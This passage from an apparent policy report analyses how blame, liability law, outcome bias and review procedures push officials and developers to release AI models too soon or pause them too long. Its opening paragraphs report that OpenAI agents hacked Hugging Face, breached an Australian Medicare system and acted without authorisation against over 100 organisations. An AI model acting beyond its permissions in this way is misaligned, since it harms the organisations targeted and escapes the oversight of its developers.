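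These cases also suggest that harm from AI can stay hidden for months. Neither OpenAI nor the Australian government noticed the Medicare breach when it happened. Since July, OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and some of them might never have found out otherwise. If victims depend on the developer to tell them, officials and companies may be less likely to be blamed for a harmful decision than the FDA is after a drug injures people in an unusual way.

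The breaches are also poor examples of release errors. OpenAI was still testing the agents that attacked Hugging Face. After the Australian case, it promised to watch its models more closely during training, which suggests that the agent there was not an ordinary public product either. People blamed the companies for how they developed and tested models. The 2026 record so far has no clear case of anyone blaming a company or official for publicly releasing a model that then caused a disaster.

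### Why a developer may release too soon

The simple model of blame also applies to developers if *A* and *D* include money as well as blame. *A* is then what a developer expects to lose by releasing a bad AI model, and *D* is what it expects to lose by holding back a good one. When criminals misuse an AI model, their victims bear most of the harm, while the developer may lose some customers or face a lawsuit. When a developer delays a good AI model, it loses sales and may lose customers to a rival.

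Suppose *A* is 0.2 and *D* is 0.9. The developer releases any model whose chance of being good is above

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.9) = 0.18

A decision-maker with a threshold of 18 percent would release all of 100 models that each had a 25 percent chance of being good, including about 75 bad ones. It would disagree with the cautious official described earlier, whose threshold was 89 percent, about every model whose chance of being good fell between those thresholds.

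| Who decides | Loss from releasing a bad model | Loss from holding back a good one | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who weighs both errors equally | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| An official who faces blame mainly for release | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.89 |
| A developer that counts only its own losses | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| A developer that also counts damage of 1 to the public from either error | 1.2 | 1.9 | 0.39 |
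| A developer that the law makes pay for more of the harm | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.50 |

The last row describes what some officials now want. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, suggested in September that developers should be liable if agents they instruct in a cybersecurity test hack somebody. Australia's proposed criminal offence would have a similar effect. But penalties could also be too high. If *A* rose to 3 while *D* stayed at 0.9, the developer's threshold would be 0.77, and the developer would start holding back models that were probably good.

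OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra can be consistent with the idea that developers release too readily. The company had just been through several embarrassing breaches and already had a similar model on sale, so another incident would have done it more damage than usual and a delay would have done it less. If *A* had risen to 0.6 and *D* had fallen to 0.3, its threshold would have been 0.67 even if it cared only about itself. It may also have cared about the public, and we can't tell from one decision which motive was stronger.

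### What leaders said about slowing down

Semafor reports in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that in February Anthropic dropped its pledge to stop developing more capable models if it lacked adequate safeguards. The company would no longer pause if it had no significant lead over a competitor. This is good evidence that developers feel the disadvantages of delay, because Anthropic had presented the pledge as a safety measure and could expect criticism for abandoning it.

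In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide cooperation on the speed of progress, and international cooperation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that companies should pace the frontier, and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right", according to the news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

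The essay and the February change can both make sense for a company that fears losing to its rivals. *D* might be 0.9 if only Anthropic pauses, because customers can go elsewhere, but 0.2 if every leading company slows down. With *A* at 0.2 in both cases, Anthropic's threshold would rise from 0.18 to 0.5. A coordinated slowdown could correct the incentive to release too soon, but it would also make delay errors harder to detect, because customers couldn't see what they were missing by looking at a rival's model.

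A company gives up much less by making statements like these than by pausing. Anthropic committed to taking only one of the three steps on its own, which was to admit outside evaluators, and Altman promised to match it. Similarly, in its statement on the Fable 5 order, Anthropic supported giving the government power to block unsafe models, provided that the process is fair and transparent, even though the company was fighting the use of that kind of power.

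President Trump rejected a general slowdown in late September, saying the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue*, 2026). He considers AI vital to American interests, so he may expect more blame for falling behind China than for an accident at home. But leaving a model on sale after a specific warning about it is harder than promising never to slow an industry, and his own administration had forced the withdrawal of Fable 5 three months earlier.

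### Does the public fear speed or delay?

Polls suggest that most Americans worry more about speed than delay. In October, CBS News reported a survey by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, in which 64 percent of American adults said AI was developing "too fast". Eight in ten thought it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

In a 2025 Gallup survey of more than 3,000 American adults, 80 percent wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if that meant slower development. Only 9 percent preferred developing AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules. Gallup asked people to weigh rules against speed, whereas asking only whether something is moving too fast leaves out what they would give up if it slowed down.

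These answers give politicians some reason to expect approval for caution, but they do not measure blame. As with disaster prevention, people may favour caution in a survey and still not reward it in an election. Neither AI survey asked people about giving up a model they already used. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast can still be angry when the government switches off the model she works with.

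## How could later review judge a pause and a release by the same standard?

People who review a decision about an AI model usually know how it turned out. This helps them much more with a release than with a pause, because a released model leaves a record of what people did with it. There are four possible outcomes:

| Outcome | What a reviewer can see | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A release that goes well | Satisfied users and no disaster | A good decision, even if the risk was reckless |
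| A release that does harm | Victims, if somebody can trace the harm to the model | A bad decision, even if the risk was reasonable |
| A pause that was needed | Lost sales, complaints and no disaster | An unnecessary pause |
| A pause that was not needed | Lost sales, complaints and no disaster | An unnecessary pause |

A pause that prevented a disaster looks the same to a later reviewer as one that was unnecessary. Suppose an official pauses 100 models until their developers have made them safe, and each would otherwise have had a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster. The pauses prevent about five disasters, but the reviewer sees only the losses from 100 delays. Because nobody can tell which five pauses were needed, the official gets complaints about all 100 and no credit for the disasters prevented.

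Whether a release or a delay counts as an error depends on how it turned out, so even a sensible decision can count as one. A fair reviewer would have to judge the quality of a decision separately from its result, which people find very hard.

### How the result changes people's judgment

*Outcome bias* is the tendency to judge a decision by its result, even when the result is no evidence of how well the person decided. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students about a 55-year-old man with chest pain. An operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 percent of patients die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. The students rated the decision from -3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average rating was 0.85 when the man survived and -0.05 when he died, although the physician had known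 the same things in both cases.

Each student rated several pairs of cases that differed only in the result. They preferred the decision with the good result in 44 percent of pairs and the one with the bad result in 9 percent. Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students whether they should take results into account. Seven said no, but their ratings still favored decisions with good results.

In another experiment, 111 students in a course on decision-making imagined that a classmate was drawing cards on their behalf, with $20 for each of them if the card was red. The classmate could use an ordinary deck, in which half the cards were red, or a "mystery deck" with an unknown share. In one version, the classmate tried the mystery deck first and then switched to the ordinary one. Switching makes sense after a loss, which suggests that the mystery deck has few red cards, but not after a win.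 Yet the students tended to trust the classmate more after two wins, when the reasoning was worse, than after two losses. After the wins, 13 students became more willing to let the classmate decide for them and one became less willing. After the losses, 3 became more willing and 12 less.

The original medical experiment was small, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart surgery case with 692 people, each of whom read only one version. They rated the decision 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations higher when the surgery succeeded than when it failed. This means that a person judging a success will give a better rating than a person judging a failure roughly 71 to 78 times in 100. The comparable figure for omission bias was about 62 in 100. Even among people who said that results should not count, the difference between success and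 failure was 0.64 standard deviations.

*Hindsight bias*, a separate problem, makes people overestimate how likely a result was before it happened. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, Fischhoff found that people who learned how an event had ended thought that ending had been more probable, and were largely unaware that the knowledge had influenced them. A reviewer with this bias will think the warning signs were obvious when a released model has been used in an attack, but will think there was never much danger when a pause has been uneventful.

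Telling a reviewer the original probabilities could reduce hindsight bias, but would not by itself remove outcome bias. Baron and Hershey told their students the exact risk, and the students still rated the physician lower when the patient died.

When people judge a decision, they also consider what would have happened otherwise, if they can find out. Baron and Hershey described a man who accepts a certain $200 instead of an 80 percent chance of $300. On a scale from -30 to 30, students rated his choice 15.1 when they learned that the gamble would have lost, and 9.3 when they learned that it would have won. Someone who pauses a model rarely benefits from such a comparison, because reviewers seldom find out what its release would have done.

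Results are still useful evidence when a reviewer doesn't know what the decision-maker knew. A disaster is a good reason to check whether someone ignored a warning. But Baron and Hershey point out that governments rarely set up commissions of inquiry into decisions that turned out well, so officials who took a reckless risk and got lucky escape the same check.

### When nobody can impose the blame

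Fear of blame restrains a decision-maker only if somebody will be able to impose it, so an official guided by blame becomes less careful as bad releases become more likely to destroy society. In the simple model of blame from earlier, *A* is the blame an official expects for releasing a bad product and *D* is the blame for holding back a good one. Suppose that *D* is 0.2 and that a bad release always brings blame with a severity of 1 if people are still able to assign it. If 10 percent of bad releases would destroy society and the rest would do ordinary harm, *A* is 0.9 and the official releases any model with more than a 0.9 / 1.1, or 82 percent, chance of being good. If 90 percent of bad releases would destroy society, *A* is only 0.1 and the threshold falls to 0.1 / 0.3, or 33 percent.

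These figures are invented and leave out the official's wish to stay alive. But if she cares only about her own survival, she still counts one death where the public would count billions.

Penalties also have a limit. An agency can dismiss an official only once, whether her decision killed a thousand people or a million. A company can lose no more than it owns, and lawyers call someone who cannot pay for the harm they cause *judgment-proof*. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) proposes that, in practice, a frontier AI company be considered judgment-proof if it could not pay about $20 billion in damages. Insurers could feasibly cover all or most of that amount. Much larger disasters are possible, and Gabriel Weil, a law professor, writes in the magazine Noema that a company facing certain bankruptcy has no financial reason to care how much more harm it does.

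The economists Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, built a model of this problem. A developer sells an AI system to *N* users, and each additional user causes an expected harm *e* to every person in the economy, including the developer. If *v* is what the system is worth to a user, the developer profits from releasing it whenever

*v* > *e*

but society benefits only if

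*v* > (*N* + 1) × *e*

because *N* users and the developer all suffer the harm. A tax equal to the harm the system actually does to other people would make the developer's choice match society's, provided that the developer could always pay it. Guerreiro and colleagues then limit the tax to the developer's revenue, and the developer starts to release systems that are too dangerous.

A simplified example, made up for this report, shows why. Suppose a system would earn $10 billion but has a 10 percent chance of doing $200 billion of damage to others. The expected damage is $20 billion, twice what the system would earn, so nobody should release it.

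| What the developer pays | Expected payment | Expected profit | Does it gain from release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $10 billion | Yes |
| All the damage, after it happens | $20 billion | -$10 billion | No |
| Damage up to its revenue, after it happens | $1 billion | $9 billion | Yes |
| Expected damage in advance, up to its revenue | $10 billion | $0 | No |

When payment is limited to revenue, the developer would make the same choice even if the possible damage were $2 trillion. Charging the developer for the risk before anyone knows whether a disaster will happen solves this. But the government then needs to know the probability of disaster, and the developer may have better information and a reason to lie.

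### Can damages for near misses replace damages for disasters?

Weil observes in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes after which nobody could be compensated. He therefore wants courts to make developers pay for such risks when a smaller accident reveals them. If an AI system caused harm that a court could still compensate, and the same weakness could have caused a catastrophe, the developer would pay *punitive damages* on top of compensation for the victims.

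For example, using invented numbers, suppose that a weakness causes one disaster costing $1 trillion for every 1,000 near misses, and that each near miss does $10 million of damage. Compensation alone would cost the developer $10 billion for the 1,000 near misses. If courts added $1 billion to each award, the developer would also pay for the disaster, in amounts it might be able to afford.

This would need new law. In *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, a summary of the paper for the forum LessWrong, Weil explains that American courts award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and have never based them on harm that did not happen. Weil also wants *strict liability*, which would make developers pay even if nobody could prove they were careless. Under current law, a victim would have to identify a reasonable precaution that the developer failed to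 take, and not building the system doesn't count as one.

Near-miss damages could lead a developer to prevent near misses without preventing the disaster. If it cut near misses per disaster from 1,000 to 100, its extra payments would fall by 90 percent, but the disaster would be just as likely. Weil accepts this objection in the comments under his summary. He would award punitive damages only to the extent that the best precautions against the small accident would also reduce the larger danger. He also concedes that his proposal works poorly if companies expect few warning accidents before a catastrophe.

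Many victims of the 2026 AI breaches found out only because OpenAI told them. A company that might have to pay $1 billion for each near miss would have a strong reason to keep quiet, so courts or regulators would also need to punish concealment heavily.

In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) adds that such damages may violate the constitutional right to due process, and that courts would make unreliable guesses about how a small accident relates to a catastrophe. Developers might find it safer to invest in good lawyers than in safety research. He proposes instead that developers pay the government a fee for each large training run, based on its estimated risk, in return for cover against disasters. He warns against copying the fees for nuclear power. Those depended on each plant's maximum output, so operators gained nothing by running a plant more safely.

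Weil has kept arguing for liability, and in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) he rejects the view that lawsuits should mainly fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. A Harvard College notice (2026) for a February talk lists among his proposals strict liability, punitive damages, and compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities. An insurer would then have to accept the risk before a developer could go ahead, which helps if the developer's leaders underestimate it.

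All these payments make a bad release more expensive for the developer, but none of them penalises anyone for an unnecessary pause. Trout's other paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), cites frontier AI's possible benefits to others as a reason to keep insurance affordable. It proposes strict liability with a cap, and notes that a company's ability to pay already limits its liability in practice.

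### Should reviewers judge the method or the result?

One way to reduce outcome bias is to judge people by how they decided, given what they could know at the time (process accountability), rather than by what happened (outcome accountability). An official would then not lose her job over bad luck, and a reviewer could examine a pause as easily as a release, because both decisions leave a record of how the official reached them.

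However, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, found that outcome accountability led to better forecasts. They ran a ten-month tournament in which 1,850 people answered up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. All of them received training in forecasting. Chang and colleagues then assigned them at random to one of three kinds of accountability:

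1. Under outcome accountability, only the accuracy of their forecasts counted.
2. Under process accountability, half of their score came from habits that had gone with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often. The other half came from how useful other forecasters found their written reasons.
3. Under hybrid accountability, accuracy and process counted equally.

Chang and colleagues measured accuracy with the *Brier score*, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and what happened. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst scores 2. If a forecaster gives an event a 75 percent chance and it happens, the score is (1 - 0.75)² + (0 - 0.25)² = 0.125.

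| Accountability | Brier score of the group's average forecast | Forecasts that led readers to change their own |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.277 | 8.2% |
| Hybrid | 0.297 | 9.9% |
| Process | 0.330 | 10.6% |

The difference in accuracy is moderate. A forecaster would score 0.277 by always giving the correct answer a 63 percent chance, and 0.330 by always giving it 59 percent. But outcome accountability's lead grew as the tournament went on. For individual forecasters, hybrid accountability did about as well as outcome accountability.

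Process accountability was better at spreading knowledge. People wrote more persuasive explanations when their explanations counted, and readers who changed their forecasts became more accurate 85 percent of the time. Any accountability may also be better than none, since a separate group without it scored 0.411, but Chang and colleagues caution that they did not randomly assign people to that comparison.

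These results may not apply to decisions about frontier AI. The forecasters answered many questions and soon learned whether they had been right, so luck largely averaged out. An official may decide about only a few models, wait years for the results, and never learn what would have happened otherwise, so judging her by one result would mostly measure luck.

An agency could use both methods. It could ask its testers for many short forecasts, such as whether outsiders will find a way around a new safeguard within 30 days, and score them against what happens. It could then judge the rare decision to halt a model by the reasoning behind it, including whether the official relied on the testers with the best scores.

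Process accountability can also encourage delay. Chang and colleagues note that following standard practice is politically safe, because someone who fails can say they did everything currently considered best practice. An official who asks for one more test will always look thorough. A fair standard would therefore have to count failing to consider the harm from waiting as a fault, just like failing to consider the danger of going ahead.

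The effect of accountability also depends on its timing and audience. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews research on when accountability reduces bias and when it makes bias worse. In an interview with Beck, *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable*, Tetlock says that people think more self-critically if they know before they decide that they will have to explain themselves to an audience they respect but whose views they do not know. People who have already acted mostly look for reasons why they were right, and those who know what the audience wants tend to move towards it.

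*Do the Right Thing* reports a similar problem among advertising agency staff in a simulated meeting. Accountability sometimes led them to emphasise what was acceptable to the people they answered to rather than what was most accurate. A review panel of only AI critics would therefore encourage officials to exaggerate danger, and a panel of investors would encourage them to exaggerate the harm from waiting. It would be better to choose reviewers with mixed views, and to tell officials that they will be reviewed but not by whom.

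### Writing down both errors before the decision

Before halting or allowing a release, an official could write down the chance of serious harm, how much a delay would reduce it, and what people would lose by waiting. This would make it harder for a reviewer to claim later that everyone had known how things would turn out. It would also make a mistaken delay easier to see, since the official would have to put a figure on lost benefits that people would otherwise never discuss.

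Baron and Hershey recommend that reviewers sometimes reanalyse a decision from the position of the person who made it, and a written estimate would help them do this. But the bias would not disappear, since the students who knew the 8 percent risk still showed it. A stronger safeguard would be to have some reviewers judge the written record without knowing the outcome. That may be impossible after a famous disaster, but it should be easy for most pauses.

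The main objection is that officials who want a pause can exaggerate the danger, while developers who want a release can play it down. Trout suggests using the *Bayesian Truth Serum*, a survey method in which experts give their own answer and predict what other experts will answer. It pays them more for answers that are more common than the group predicted. In theory, experts do best by being honest if they expect most of the others to be honest too. Trout would therefore have independent experts greatly outnumber developers, and would fine people who agreed on their answers in advance. He admits that the method needs more testing.

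Estimates of very rare disasters would still be rough, however people collected them. If experts' figures range from 0.1 to 10 percent, an average of 3 percent looks more precise than it is. The record should include the whole range so a reviewer can see whether the decision depended on picking a convenient number.

### Deadlines, expiry dates and reviews of long delays

A deadline for decisions makes an official's slowness visible, but it can also lead to rushed approvals, as the FDA's experience suggests. If a halt instead expires after 90 days unless an official renews it, she has to give new reasons for each extension and cannot keep the model on hold by doing nothing.

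A halt could expire while the problem remains, or officials could renew every halt as a formality, using the same paragraph each time. A reasonable rule might allow renewal only if the official states what has changed since the last decision and what result would end the halt. Trout recommends expiry dates for his insurance programme and notes that American schemes for nuclear accidents and terrorism have them. Those dates apply to whole programmes, so they are weak evidence about halting a single product.

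Guerreiro and colleagues identify a related problem with threats. A regulator could announce that it will ban any AI system that is more ambitious than society would choose. But once a developer has paid to build one, the regulator may find that allowing it does more good than banning it. The developer can foresee this and ignore the threat. A promise that a halt will end on day 90 is equally hard to believe if everyone expects officials to extend it while the danger remains.

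Governments could investigate long delays as well as accidents. For example, an outside body could examine every halt that lasted more than 180 days, along with a random sample of ordinary decisions. This would correct the habit of investigating only visible failures.

A sample that includes successes can also show whether officials estimate risks well. Suppose two officials each allow 100 releases, and five of each official's releases do serious harm. The first official estimated the risk at 5 percent every time, and the second at 1 percent. Reviewers who examined only the harmful releases would find five failures for each official. With the full record, they would see that the first judged the risk about right and the second probably underestimated it badly.

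Such reviews would take time away from new decisions, and frontier AI may never provide 100 comparable cases. They would also often need an estimate of the harm each delay caused, and the long dispute over drug lag shows how uncertain such an estimate can be. But a reviewer can fault some delays without one, such as when a finished safety report sat unread for two months.

### Who can appeal?

If officials had to publish their reasons for a halt, outsiders could check whether the danger was real and whether the halt was a sensible response. A right of appeal would let an independent reviewer overturn a bad decision while it still mattered. Both measures would mainly correct mistaken delays.

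The developer could nearly always appeal against a pause, as Anthropic surely would have done over the Fable 5 suspension. But the people a release might harm don't yet know who they are, so nobody would appeal on their behalf. Hearing only appeals against pauses would push officials towards release. To balance this, the law could let an independent safety body appeal against a decision to allow a model.

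Secrecy is another difficulty, because a full explanation of why a model is dangerous might teach criminals how to use it. Officials could give a court or panel the full reasons and publish a summary, but the public would then have to trust the people who had seen the evidence. Publishing reasons can also make officials stubborn, since people tend to defend what they have said publicly, so someone other than the original official should decide the appeal.

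### Releasing a model in stages

Staged release makes both mistaken releases and mistaken pauses easier to see. A small first release can reveal harm before millions of people have the model. It also lets some people experience the benefits, so an official who later stops the model will hear from users who know what they are losing.

Guerreiro and colleagues find that developers test too little unless they are required to. When a system is close to existing ones and uncertainty about harm is low, both the developer and society prefer to release it at once. When uncertainty is very high, both prefer a small test first. In between, the developer releases the system to everyone, although society would be better off with a test. A regulator that can require a test, and then approve or refuse the full release, corrects the lack of testing but does not stop developers from building systems that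 are too risky.

A developer must also be able to withdraw the model after the test, which it cannot do once it has published the weights. Some harms may appear only after the test ends. Guerreiro and colleagues allow for this by assuming that a test reduces uncertainty without removing it. In their model, a system can look fairly harmless in the test while its risks remain too uncertain to justify release.

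The first users may also press an official to keep a dangerous model available. She would be less exposed to this pressure if she stated publicly before the test which results would lead her to stop it.

### A 90-day halt, judged afterwards

Suppose an official can halt a new model for 90 days while its developer improves the safeguards. Before deciding, she writes down these estimates, which are invented for this example:

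| What she estimates | Her figure |
|---|---|
| Chance of a serious attack in the first year, if the model comes out now | 5% |
| Chance of a serious attack in the first year, if it comes out after 90 days | 2% |
| Damage from such an attack | $40 billion |
| Benefits lost while people wait | $10 million a day |

The halt would reduce the chance of an attack by three percentage points, which is worth 0.03 × $40 billion = $1.2 billion. It would cost 90 × $10 million = $900 million. On her figures, the halt is worth $300 million more than it costs, so she orders it.

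In the first scenario, the model comes out on day 91 and a year passes without an attack. Critics say the official wasted $900 million because of an imaginary danger. They think the risk was only 0.5 percent at the start and 0.2 percent with the new safeguards.

The uneventful year is weak evidence about who was right. The chance of no attack after the halt was 98 percent if the official's figures were correct and 99.8 percent if the critics' were. A reviewer who began by thinking each side equally likely to be right should now give the official a 0.98 / (0.98 + 0.998), or 49.5 percent, chance of being right, down from 50 percent.

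The reviewer can learn much more from the record, such as whether the official took her 5 percent figure from careful tests or from one alarming conversation. The reviewer may also find that the developer finished the safeguards on day 40 and nobody told it to go ahead. In that case, the last 50 days of the halt cost $500 million and reduced no risk. The reviewer could then conclude, without needing a disaster as evidence, that the official was right to start the halt but wrong to let it continue.

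In the second version, a rival releases a similar model during the halt, without the extra safeguards. Criminals use it in an attack that does $40 billion of damage. Outcome bias will lead people to praise the official, even if her 5 percent estimate was a guess.

This time the result is evidence about the danger, provided that the two models were similar. An attack was ten times as likely under the official's estimate of 5 percent as under the critics' 0.5 percent. A reviewer who had thought the two estimates equally likely to be right should now put the chance that hers was closer to the truth at 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.005), or 91 percent. Anyone who decides about the next model should take that into account. But a reviewer cannot tell from the attack whether she had good reasons for her estimate when she made it.

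Her supporters may overlook a problem the attack also raises, which is that halting one model may have prevented very little if criminals could use the rival's instead. If half of the attacks the halt was meant to prevent would have happened anyway with another model, the halt was worth only $600 million, which is less than it cost. It stops being worthwhile once that share exceeds a quarter. The official should therefore have estimated how likely a rival was to release a similar model, and a reviewer should mark her down if she didn't, even though events seem to have proved her right.

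The official who allowed the rival's model deserves the same treatment. Suppose he had estimated the risk at 1 percent and thought 90 days of work would cut it to 0.5 percent. A halt would then have been worth $200 million and cost $900 million, so on his figures he was right to allow the release, although it ended in an attack. The reviewer would have to find out why two officials who looked at similar models estimated the risk at 5 percent and 1 percent, and which of them had the better evidence.
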